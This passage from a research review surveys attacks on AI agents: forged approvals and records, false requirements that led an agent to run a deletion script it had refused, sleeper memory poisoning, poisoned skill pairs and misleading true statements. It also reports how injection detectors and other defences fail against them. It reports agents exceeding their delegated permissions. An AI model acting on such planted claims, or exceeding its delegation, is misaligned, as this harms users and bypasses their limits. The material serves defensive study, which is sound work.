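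As in the refund example, the assistant lost track of who had supplied the claim. It treated the quoted message as Michelle's, though all it had was text under her name inside someone else's email. Forged records instead exploit a model's confusion about where one message ends and another begins. Genuine email threads also carry earlier messages as text in the body of the latest email, and whoever sends that email can edit the text. The mail service verifies the address of the new email's sender but not the quoted text. A search of Michelle's sent mail could have exposed the forgery, but the test assistant's only tool was for sending email.

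This also explains why the assistant's earlier caution did not protect it. It had refused the first email because it acted only on what its user had authorised, and the forgery made it look as if the user had given that authorisation. Training a model to defer more strictly to its user would not help against someone who can write in the user's name.

An agent can also exceed a real permission without anyone lying about it. In a separate test of 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards an outside contact's email and asks the agent to do something within its delegation, such as creating a ticket, and also to write to the contact, which the user has not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the contact in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34%, and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had added that outside communication needed her sign-off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never wrote to the contact, and GPT-5.2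 did in 12%. The explicit limit helped a great deal in these scenarios, but none of them included a forged message claiming that the user had lifted it.

### Arguments in place of permission

In the experiment on judgement, the attacker could only argue that sending a reply was the right thing to do, for instance because silence would harm the user or because a good assistant would handle such a small matter. It could not forge messages or claim that anyone had agreed to anything. These arguments rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report results for GPT-5.2, where the attack succeeded in 79.0% of cases.

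They warn against taking that figure as a measurement, because the attacker did not reliably follow its rules and some of its successful emails still claimed in some way that the user had agreed, although the judge had instructions to disqualify such emails. They treat the experiment as a source of examples, such as emails that describe the reply as a formality or address the assistant as the person expected to answer.

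Even the emails that kept to the rules made factual claims as well as arguments. In one run, a conference organiser writes that the user is in meetings all day and will lose his place on a panel unless somebody confirms it. The assistant repeats as fact that he is unavailable and offers to confirm on his behalf. Whether he can be reached matters because an assistant with doubts ought to ask him. In the terms of Zhang, Zheng and Yang, the claim *masks* a precondition, since it makes asking the user look impossible. An appeal to someone's interests nearly always depends on some factual claim like this, so persuading an agent is hard to separate from deceiving it in practice.

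### Claimed authorisation in coding agents

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, came across false permissions without setting out to study them. They built an automated researcher that looks for weaknesses in other agents. Before writing an attack, it must state why the attack should work, under what condition, and what observation would refute the explanation. It then runs the attack in a sandbox and compares the outcome with its prediction. It keeps an explanation only if there are at least three confirmations, including at least one from an attack that caused the harm, and few enough refutations.

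The targets were Claude Code and Codex, each run with MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of its maker's own models. Across three benchmarks, this made 18 combinations. The search kept 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues sort into eight families. The largest family, "Claimed authorization", has 29 explanations and appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations. One of these explanations is that the agent accepts a claim of ownership in place of credentials if nothing else checks whether the action is authorised. Eight tests confirmed this explanation and none refuted it.

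The size of the family is a poor measure of how often such claims succeed, because it partly depends on which areas the search happened to cover. Claimed authorisation also had the highest refutation rate of the eight families, at 20.1% of observations, compared with 7.0% for attacks that split the harm across several innocent-looking steps.

The ownership example comes from AgentHazard, a benchmark in which the attacker is the user and talks to the agent directly. With one attempt per case, attacks built on the kept explanations succeeded in 77.4% of AgentHazard cases against Claude Code and 74.8% against Codex. On AgentDyn, where the attacker can only alter what the agent's tools return, they succeeded in 25.0% and 20.2%. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, but these results give no reason to assume that a lie will work as well from a web page or an email as it does from the user.

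### False requirements

A false requirement can get an agent to do something it has just refused to do. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created a script containing commands to delete files, then refused to run it on the grounds that this was risky and unrelated to the user's task. After the researchers added a false error to the application's log and presented the same script in the project's README as the necessary repair, the agent ran it.

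The deception used a log entry to indicate that something was broken and a README to connect the script to the fault. The log entry made the README more persuasive, because an agent has little reason to follow a repair procedure if nothing needs repairing.

Rong and colleagues call such a claim a *deceptive premise*, meaning task-relevant information that creates a false impression and makes a later harmful step look causally connected to what the user wants. Their system, Conartist, produces these premises automatically. It plants one in a file or web page the agent is likely to read, monitors the agent's actions, and then either plants another premise or builds the harmful step on those already in place. If the agent refuses because evidence is missing, Conartist can forge it.

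The main test used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a user's computer. It had 576 attack cases based on 80 user tasks, with up to three attempts at each. The table gives attack success rates for Conartist, for a single planted command, and for MUZZLE, an earlier automated attack that also rewrites its text in response to what the agent does.

| Model | Single command | MUZZLE | Conartist |
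|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.00% | 17.71% | 32.12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.00% | 11.28% | 22.92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00% | 7.12% | 21.35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.00% | 5.56% | 17.19% |

The comparison with MUZZLE is fairer because the single command never adapted. Conartist's success also depended heavily on the setting. Against GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 54% of database cases and no web browsing cases. Under attack, the agents still completed 87% to 92% of their users' tasks, so a user who looked only at the result would often have had no reason to suspect an attack.

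On a second, much smaller benchmark of 24 attacks placed in Reddit pages, Conartist succeeded in 66.67% of cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and 16.67% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's service screened the screenshots sent to Claude Sonnet 5.5 for injections. The model completed only 41.67% of its users' tasks, which suggests that the screening also blocked legitimate work.

It is hard to tell how much of Conartist's success is due to its premises, because the test cannot separate the contributions of its components. Without the component that adapts the premises, the success rate on OpenClaw fell from 32.12% to 1.91%. But it fell almost as far, to 2.08%, without the component that learns from the agent's security checks. Both rates are well below the 15.63% that the complete system reached on its first attempt alone, so the components evidently depend on one another. Some of the premises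 were false assurances that a source was official, not false requirements.

An agent's suspicion did not reliably stop the attacks. Of 185 successful attacks, 144 got past security checks that the agent had started on its own initiative. In some, the agent looked for confirmation in a place the attacker could write to, and found what the attacker had planted there. In others, the check itself did the damage, because the agent opened a link or read protected data to find out whether a claim was true, and by then it was too late for rejecting the claim to help.

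The results in the table assume an attacker who can watch the agent at work and change what it reads, but someone attacking a stranger's agent can usually do neither. Rong and colleagues therefore also tested stored strategies without any view of the agent's internal run. The success rate was 3.65% when they changed the goal of the user's task and 2.78% when they assigned tasks at random. A claim that a database needs repair is unlikely to work on an agent that is booking a hotel. Low rates may still be enough for an attacker who plants the same claim in many places, especially since developing an attack on OpenClaw cost only about ten US cents per case.

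### Is a false requirement a disguised command?

An agent cannot tell whether a sentence is an attack by checking whether it is phrased as a command. A false requirement names the step the attacker wants, just as a command would. "You need a licence to continue" and "buy a licence" call for the same payment. Honest software documentation also consists largely of commands, so an agent that refused all commands could not follow installation instructions.

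An agent that obeys a planted command takes the step because the text told it to, while an agent misled by a false requirement takes it because the user's task seems to need it. If the task changes so that the step no longer serves it, a false requirement should lose its effect, but a command should not. Finding out that the requirement is false also removes the agent's reason to act, while a command makes no claim that the agent could disprove.

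The script that the agent first refused fits this account, because only its apparent connection to the task changed. The low success rates on changed tasks also fit, though a stored attack can fail because the agent never opens the file that contains it. Neither result is a clean test, because the README presented a procedure, which is close to a command, and the false log entry gave the agent a reason to follow it. A purer case would contain only the log entry and leave the agent to choose the repair. When a text contains both, one model may act on the claim and another on the instruction, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

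An agent may lack permission to meet a requirement even when the requirement is real. A licence fee may be genuine, for example, and the user may still not want to pay it. An agent that pays a false fee has usually assumed both that the payment is necessary and that its delegation covers whatever turns out to be necessary. The attacker has to supply only the first assumption. Users invite the second when they ask an agent to get something working and don't mention cost. The definition of injection by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues depends on what a source has the authority to determine, which separates requirements from permission in a similar way. A seller has the authority to set the price of his licence, but not to decide whether the user buys it.

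### A false fee and a fake site on the live web

Criminals have already put claims of this kind on public websites. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two operations that the security company found in use and tested on 26 models.

One site posed as the documentation for a Python software library. Its makers filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the library would find it. In hidden text and search-engine metadata, they claimed that a certain error meant a licence key was missing and that a $3 developer licence would fix it. The page offered both agents and human visitors payment by card or cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, it generated a worthless key.

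Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and told it to work independently on coding problems with no spending limit. It then let the agent read the site in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so the result shows that the page can deceive these four, but not how often.

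Zscaler's test also does not isolate the effect of the false requirement. The hidden text contained both a claim that the fee was necessary and an instruction to pay it, and Zscaler did not test a version of the page with only the claim. It is also not known whether any agent has paid the fee outside the laboratory. The cryptocurrency address on the page had received money, but in larger amounts than the fee, and Zscaler suspects this money came from earlier frauds.

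The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, under a similar web address. Its hidden text combined an old-fashioned command to disregard previous instructions with false statements that the address was DeBank's verified one. No payment was involved. Zscaler asked each model which addresses could be trusted, and a model failed if it believed the fake address was genuine. That belief might lead to harm later, for example if the model sent a user there to log in.

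None of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site when they could also see the genuine one. Only GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages without the genuine site, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when the fake appeared alone. One failure in 26 under each of the last two conditions is too few to show how much the genuine site helped, but the results are consistent with the case of Michelle's assistant, which also had nothing to compare the forgery with.

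## False beliefs stored in memory, and true statements that mislead

An agent that mistakes a fake web address for a real one does no harm until it acts on the mistake. If the agent has no memory, the mistake disappears when the session ends. But many assistants now keep notes about their users between sessions. If an attacker gets a false statement into these notes, the agent may act on it weeks later, when the page or email it came from is no longer in the agent's context.

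Suppose a user asks the refund agent to summarise a travel policy that a stranger has tampered with. While reading the policy, the agent saves a false note that the department head has approved all of one employee's claims for the year. A month later, the user asks the agent to pay the approved requests. The agent searches its notes on approvals, finds this one among the true ones, and pays the employee's claims.

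### How a belief gets from one session to another

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this *sleeper memory poisoning*. Their attacker controls a document that the assistant will read, but cannot see or edit its memory and takes no part in the later session. Let $M$ be the memory, $U$ the user's input together with any attached document, and $U'$ the input in the later session. Then

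$$M' = M \cup W(U, M), \qquad y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

where $W$ writes new memories, $R$ retrieves the ones that seem relevant, and $G$ produces the answer or action $y$. The attacker's document is part of $U$ but not of $U'$, so it can affect $y$ only through the updated memory $M'$.

The attack works only if the assistant saves the false memory, the memory stays in storage, a later request retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. The attacker's document includes reusable instructions that get the assistant to save the memory, which the researchers refined automatically on other models. Many systems retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the user's request, so the attacker can also word the false memory to resemble likely requests.

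The researchers tested the writing stage with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The memory was meant to change the assistant's answers in 500 pairs and its actions, such as how it handles files, in the other 200. To test the later stages separately, they put false memories into a pool with genuine ones, regardless of how often the model had written such memories itself, and gave the model a new task. Tasks that tested actions ran in a simulated OpenClaw environment. The table shows how often each model wrote the false memory when it managed its own memory, and how often it used a retrieved one in a task on a related topic.

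| Model | Written, answers | Written, actions | Used, answers | Used, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely wrote false memories meant to influence its actions, but it acted on 60% of those already in its memory. Its caution about documents did not carry over to its own notes. All six models wrote fewer false memories when a separate program decided what to save, though DeepSeek V4-Pro's rate for false memories meant to influence actions was still 82.5%.

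In the action tests, the system retrieved the false memory in 94% to 98% of later tasks on a related topic, compared with 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Even when the system retrieved the memory for an unrelated task, the models acted on it in only 6% to 17% of cases. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory works best when it resembles useful background to the task, because the agent can then follow it and still appear to do what the user asked.

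The full attack, from document to later behaviour, succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related action tasks, depending on the model, and in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations. The 3.0% is presumably Claude's, since it rarely saved the false memory. The researchers also tried some of the successful attacks by hand on live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. These trials confirm that the memory-writing stage works on real products, but they do not show how often a new attack would succeed, because these attacks had already worked once.

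### Stored facts and stored orders

These results combine the effects of false facts and commands. The assistant writes the memory because the document instructs it to, which is instruction injection. The later effect depends on what the memory says. The published examples aimed at actions are preferences, such as that the user wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. This is a false statement about the user, and an agent that believes it misjudges what it has been delegated to do, as Michelle's assistant did. But it also names the action to take, so it works as a standing instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues do not report separate results for memories that only state a fact, such as that someone has approved a claim, so the rates of 60% to 89% may not apply to them.

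A stored statement can affect an agent's behaviour without containing an order. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had agents divide points between members of their own group and members of another. The agents favoured their own group, but stopped when the researchers told them that the other group was human. The researchers then planted the false belief that the other side was not human, either in the agent's profile or in the notes it saved after each round, and they report that the favouritism returned. The planted belief left the agent to decide how to divide the points. However, the attacker in this experiment could write directly to the profile or the memory, and the harm was an unfair split of points in a simulation.

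Warnings in the system prompt can make a model write fewer false memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-5.4 not to form memories from outside content, it still wrote 83.5% of the memories aimed at actions. An automatically optimised warning reduced this to zero and Kimi K2.6's rate to 2.5%, but Kimi's rate rose to 37.5% after the researchers refined the attack against that warning. They tested these defences only while memories were being written. A warning about outside content probably helps less once a false memory is stored, because the memory then looks like any other note. The researchers did not systematically test whether users would catch false memories by reviewing them, or whether storing each memory with a record of its source would help.

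### A pretext in one step and the action in another

False beliefs can also persist in ordinary files, because agents save intermediate results in a working folder and rely on them in later steps. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) exploit this reliance through *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Many skills come from public repositories, so an attacker can publish poisoned ones.

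The attack uses two skills that an agent would naturally use in sequence, such as one for writing a report and one for converting it to PDF. The first, the *grounding skill*, has the agent add an entry to a file during its normal work. This entry, the pretext, describes a situation in which a certain script would need to run. The second, the *steering skill*, has the agent read the file and run the script if the entry is there. In the refund setting, a grounding skill might have the agent log that all approvals have been reconciled, and a steering skill might have it release every payment once the log contains that entry.

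The entry acts as a false precondition, but the steering skill also contains an explicit command to run the script. Wu and colleagues removed parts of the pretext and reran the attack to find out how much the pretext contributes.

They built the attacks from 62 pairs of skills and seven harmful scripts, such as one that sends system data to an outside address. They first ordered the agent to run the script through the steering skill alone, and kept only the cases in which this failed. They then split the attack between the two skills and revised it for up to 12 rounds. The split attack succeeded in 76.2% of the remaining cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 51.2% against GLM-5.3-Flash and 44.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, all running in Claude Code. The next table gives success rates with parts of the pretext removed, and with the task split over two sessions.

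| Version of the attack | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, one session | 68.25% | 53.85% | 52.38% |
| No entry from the grounding skill | 63.28% | 51.92% | 30.95% |
| No reason in the steering skill linking the entry to the script | 10.32% | 49.04% | 46.43% |
| Neither | 17.46% | 39.43% | 29.76% |
| Complete, two sessions | 95.31% | 60.58% | 63.10% |

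The percentages match the numbers of attacks that had succeeded during construction, so these were probably repeat runs of those attacks. If so, roughly a third to a half of them failed when repeated in a single session.

Removing the planted entry lowered the attack's success rate by 21 percentage points against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only five against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two against GLM-5.3-Flash. Without the entry, the attack on Claude did hardly better than with no pretext at all, so the reason given by the steering skill had little effect unless the file seemed to confirm it. Against DeepSeek, that reason produced most of the attack's effect whether or not the file contained the entry. DeepSeek and GLM ran the script in most of the same cases without the entry, so the false state was important only for Claude.

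### Why separate sessions hide the connection

The attack worked best when Wu and colleagues split the task into two sessions that shared a folder. An agent that handles both parts in one session might notice that the entry justifying the script came from another skill a few steps earlier, and that nothing else supports it. When the task is split, the agent only writes a line to a file in the first session. In the second, it finds the file already there and only has to decide whether the harmful script makes sense given the file's contents. Wu and colleagues call this the "fait accompli" effect. A person reviewing the sessions one at a time would have the same difficulty, because the first contains no harmful action and the second contains an apparent reason for the harmful action.

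The number of refusals is consistent with this explanation. The published rates imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused to run the script about 38 times in the single-session version and never in the two-session version. Refusals fell from about 48 to six for GLM-5.3-Flash and from about 40 to ten for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a summary of the first session to the second made little difference, which suggests that the agents were not just missing the history. But some of their trust may have come from the second session's prompt, which said that the first stage was complete and that the agent should continue from the existing state. In effect, the user was vouching for the files in the folder.

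### True statements that mislead

An attacker can also mislead an agent without telling it anything false. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a single sentence to a model's evidence, designed so that the evidence supports it. The sentence targets a *warrant*, the unstated link between a piece of evidence and a conclusion.

Suppose the finance system lists a refund request as pending. The agent concludes that nobody has approved it, because it assumes that pending requests are unapproved. If the status can take a day to update, according to the system's documentation, an attacker can truthfully tell the agent so. This statement contains no instruction and doesn't claim that anyone approved the request, but it gives the agent a reason to doubt that "pending" means "unapproved". An agent that gives it too much weight may pay the refund.

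In this *one-relation attack*, an attacker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lists the warrants behind the correct answer. It picks one that matters to the answer and that the source gives some reason to qualify, then writes a sentence qualifying it. The target model sees all the original evidence plus this sentence.

Hu and colleagues use a simple model of scores to explain why one sentence can be enough. Let $\gamma$ be the margin by which the correct answer outscores a rival answer, and let $d$ be the amount by which the chosen warrant favours the correct answer over the rival. If the sentence removes a fraction $t$ of the warrant's strength, the margin becomes

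$$h(t) = \gamma - dt$$

and the rival wins when $dt > \gamma$. If the rest of the evidence would favour the correct answer on its own, then $d < \gamma$, and no sentence that weakens only this warrant can reverse the decision. The researchers did not measure these quantities inside real models.

They tested the attack on two tasks. One was to answer 1,000 medical research questions with yes, no or maybe, based on a study's abstract. The other was to judge whether each of 1,000 C or C++ functions had a security flaw; half of them did. In one case, Luna at first correctly flagged a function that puts log text into a web page in a way that could let malicious code through. The added note was a true statement that the function stays within its memory buffer. Luna then judged the function safe, with a stated confidence of 0.98, although the note concerned a different kind of flaw.

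Hu and colleagues attacked eighteen models. The eight proprietary ones were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 in three sizes each, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. The other ten were open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families. The researchers counted only cases that a model had answered correctly without the attack. They tried up to ten sentences per case, one at a time, and counted a success if any of them changed the answer to a wrong one. On average, the attack overturned 54.9% of the proprietary models' correct answers and 80.0% of the open-weight models'.

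These averages depend heavily on allowing ten attempts. The first attempt alone overturned 18.6% of the proprietary models' correct medical answers and 24.1% of their correct code answers. For the open-weight models, the figures were 25.8% and 60.4%. The open-weight code results are also hard to interpret because these models had judged only 54.4% of the functions correctly before the attack, barely better than guessing. Many of their correct answers were probably guesses, which almost any added sentence might overturn.

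Two controls tested whether the choice of sentence mattered. They used 100 cases from each task, up to three attempts per case, and Luna as both attacker and victim. The attack overturned 46.0% of the answers. Sentences that qualified a warrant irrelevant to the answer overturned 24.0%, and neutral restatements of the evidence behind the chosen warrant overturned 19.5%. The attack's success therefore seems to depend on both which warrant the sentence targets and whether it qualifies that warrant, although qualifying an irrelevant warrant still overturned about half as many answers. On code alone, the attack overturned 37% and neutral restatements 28%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.136).

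Some of the planted sentences were not true. Luna checked each sentence that had succeeded against it and found that the source did not support 11.9% of the medical ones and 4.2% of the code ones. Luna had also written the sentences, so it may have judged them too leniently.

Discussion among models did not correct the errors. Hu and colleagues had Luna, Phi-4 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 discuss cases as a team. All three had answered these cases correctly before the attack, but the planted sentence had then misled Luna. The researchers chose the cases so that the team's majority answer was wrong in exactly half of them before the discussion. After one round, it was wrong in 59.5%. All three models had read the planted sentence, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

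In all of these tests, the models only gave answers and took no actions. If a user had asked an agent to merge any code it judged safe, a wrong verdict would be a false belief about a precondition, and the attack would count as a false-precondition attack even if the planted sentence was true. But an agent might run further checks or ask the user before merging, so separate evidence is needed to show that the wrong belief leads to the harmful action. The rates for answers are a poor guide to the rates for actions. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used 42% of the false memories in the conversation tests but 83% in the action tests.

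## Why detectors of injected instructions miss these attacks

Many defences against planted text look for commands in what the agent reads or try to stop the model from obeying them. The simplest is an *instruction detector*, which screens text for commands before it enters the agent's context. A false claim of approval, a forged sender or a truthful but misleading note can pass the detector because none of them needs to contain a command.

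### What a detector measures

An instruction detector is a classifier that scores how likely a piece of text, such as the body of an email, is to contain an injected command. Its developers train it on examples of injections and of ordinary text. The agent's program blocks text that scores above a threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is one widely tested detector. Choi and colleagues describe such classifiers as looking for patterns typical of injected instructions, such as an order to ignore previous ones.

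A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Researchers therefore often report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUROC. If $s^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen attack and $s^-$ the score of a randomly chosen harmless text, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

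An AUROC of 1 means every attack scores higher than every harmless text. Random scores give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means harmless texts tend to score higher.

### Why the text is not enough

In the refund example, the attacker's email states that the department head has approved the request. The email contains no injected command, so a detector that gives it a low score is working correctly. Forged records pass for the same reason, since they consist of delimiters and plausible data. Choi and colleagues point out that these classifiers don't learn to detect either.

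Developers could also train a detector to flag claims of approval, but if its only input is the text, it cannot distinguish a false claim from a true one with the same wording. Ana, the honest employee, sends exactly the same sentence as the attacker, and her department head did approve the payment. The detector gives both emails the same score, so any threshold blocks both or neither. If every false claim in a test set were paired with a true claim in the same wording, any such detector would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

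Only the department head's decision, which is recorded in the finance system, distinguishes the two emails. Showing the detector the user's request would help it work out that approval matters for this payment, but not whether anyone gave it. The request is sometimes enough to expose a false claim, as when an email claims that the agent may send replies but the user's request, already in the agent's context, authorises it only to read messages. Even then, the detector has to compare the email with the request instead of scoring the email alone.

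Detectors can also raise false alarms, because legitimate tool results often contain instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that skills, memory and messages from third parties contain instructions by design. A user may also ask an agent to follow the steps in a document. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a paper on a defence against embedded commands, excludes such cases because obeying the document is arguably what the user wanted. Finding every command would still not show which ones the user wanted the agent to follow.

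### The paired-email test

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on their 4,200 pairs of emails. The first email in each pair asserts an authorisation, and the second has a neutral clause in its place. With the first email in each pair counted as an attack, Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

With this many emails, the differences from 0.5 are probably not due to chance, but they are too small to be useful. Prompt Guard 2 would rank a random email with a claimed authorisation above a random neutral one only 59% of the time, and the older version would more often rank the neutral one higher.

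A detector can do its job correctly and still have an AUROC of 0.5 on this test. Neither version of an email contains the kind of wording the detectors were built to find, so giving all 8,400 emails the same low score would be right. A classifier trained on such pairs might easily learn to tell the versions apart, because their wording differs, but it would then also flag honest statements of authorisation.

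Even a detector with a perfect AUROC could not determine what the agent should do with these emails, because the correct action depends entirely on the user's request, which the detectors did not see. The agent should send nothing in response to either version if the user authorised only reading, and answer both if the user asked for replies. The test shows only that someone who relies on these detectors will get almost no warning when an email claims a permission that the user never gave.

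### Training the model to ignore injections

Another approach is to train the agent's model to disregard commands in outside content. SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave SecAlign and the original Llama model the paired emails and a tool for sending replies. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

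| Model | Only reading authorised, neutral email | Only reading authorised, claimed authorisation | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, claimed authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

When the user had authorised only reading, SecAlign sent unauthorised emails far more often than Llama, the original model. The claimed authorisation raised the rate by three percentage points for SecAlign and four for Llama, so it does not explain the difference. SecAlign's training seems to have made the model less likely to keep within the user's limits in general.

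Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed only the model's response to the typical form of an injection, or that it may have been designed for a simpler setting in which outside content should never lead to action. Their system prompt, by contrast, let the assistant act when the user had authorised it or when a request matched a verifiable company policy. Neither possibility fully explains why SecAlign sent more emails than the model it came from. The result is also weak evidence about this kind of training in general, because it covers only one trained model and one system prompt.

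They then tested both models on 4,300 injections that people had written for LLMail-Inject, a public attack challenge. The models had to summarise emails containing these injections and raise a security alert about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email for the attacker, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. A model that has learned to disregard injected text may also fail to report it, leaving the user unaware of the attempted attack.

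Fine-tuning with SecAlign did better in Russinovich's tests. It was the only defence he measured that removed attacks which keep the agent's legitimate tool call but change a value in it, such as the recipient of a payment. But his attacks used embedded instructions, so the results do not show that the training helps against a false statement of fact.

### How nine set-ups handled forged records

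Choi and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they tested defences against attacks that deceived a working agent. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, faced the 108 forged-record attacks and the 935 instruction injections on AgentDojo. The injected commands succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases in every set-up, but the rate was already 0.2% without an added defence, so these results are weak evidence of how well the defences work. The success rates for forged records were very different.

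| Defence | What it does | Successful forged-record attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Screens tool results for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the actions before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomisation | Adds unpredictable characters to field names | 28.7% |
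| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence on actions | 0.0% |

With 108 attacks, one percentage point is about one attack, so the order of the four defences between 22% and 29% means little.

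*Prompt Guard 2* flagged none of the forged records. It flagged only 326 of the 935 injected commands (34.9%), which are the kind of attack it was designed to detect. However, GPT-5.2 followed almost none of the injected commands.

*AlignmentCheck* reads the whole agent context and checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14. Its reasons for referring the other 13 were unrelated to the forgery and could have led the person to decide wrongly. This kind of check struggles because a forged record does not change the task. If the user wants approved refunds paid, a payment that appears to be approved fits the request.

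*IsolateGPT* has one part of the agent write a plan from the user's request and another part carry it out. If the plan is to "pay the approved requests", an attacker can't change it, but a forged record can still determine which requests count as approved. Choi and colleagues suspect that the small improvement came from the second part attending more closely to the expected format of tool results, because it only had to run tools.

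*Progent* stopped attacks when one of its rules constrained the value the attacker had forged. It still let through 24 of the 108 attacks, which Choi and colleagues take as a sign that complete rules are hard to write. The agent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks under Progent, compared with 86.5% with no added defence.

*CaMeL* uses two models. One chooses the tool calls and never reads outside text, while the other extracts values from that text and cannot call tools. This blocks a planted command, but the second model can still misread a forged record and pass on the attacker's value. The normal version tracks the origin of each value and should have caught more of these cases, but a bug made it lose track when the second model extracted a value. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary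 tasks with it.

*Randomisation* adds random characters to field names, so an attacker can't predict what a genuine record will look like. The agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks. The attacks that still succeeded added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a history it was asked to total. The agent included the item even though its field names lacked the right characters.

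In the separate tests of six models without an agent, randomisation cut the success rate for forged JSON records from over 30% to at most 3.0%. On web pages, it worked only while the identifiers stayed secret. When the attacker had the correct identifier, the attack succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. Removing every character that could serve as a delimiter also reduced the attacks, but the models then answered about 70% of ordinary JSON questions correctly, down from over 80%.

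Searching for commands, comparing actions with the request, and fixing a plan in advance each did little to stop the attacks. Defences that restricted which data could reach an action did better, but only strict data tracking eliminated the attacks.

### Safety prompts and model judges

Instead of adding a separate detector, developers can use a safety prompt that tells the agent's model to be careful, or have a second model check each proposed action. Zhang, Zheng and Yang compared both approaches with their own defence, which requires outside evidence for each precondition. The safety prompt let through 50.96% of the unsafe tasks with an injected instruction and 85.70% of those without one. It also allowed 95.94% of the safe tasks.

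They also tested five versions of a GPT-5.4 judge. The basic version received the user's request, the proposed action, the surrounding content and a warning that this content might be planted. It had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Another version also received a list of the action's preconditions to check. Of the other three, one gave structured reasons, one took a majority vote over five answers, and one reconsidered its first answer with an attacker in mind.

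| GPT-5.4 judge | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.25% | 84.85% |
| List of preconditions | 91.00% | about 85% |
| Structured reasons | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Majority of five answers | 87.56% | 100.00% |
| Reconsidered answer | 79.27% | 71.43% |

Zhang, Zheng and Yang conclude that asking a model to assess trust is the wrong way to enforce safety. The basic judge's percentages are consistent with it approving 398 of 401 unsafe actions and 84 of 99 safe ones. If those counts are right, it blocked 15 safe actions and only three unsafe ones, so blocking at random would have worked better. That is strange, because a model that simply failed to notice deception should have approved both groups at similar rates. The material it received may have lacked whatever made the actions unsafe, or the safe and unsafe tasks may have differed in some other way that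 misled it.

The other versions are hard to assess for a different reason, as they may have been tested on very few safe tasks. Zhang, Zheng and Yang used 200 AgentDojo tasks, and the last three rows of the table are consistent with 193 unsafe tasks and seven safe ones. If that was the split, the apparent fall in safe actions allowed, from 100% to 71.43%, comes from only two tasks.

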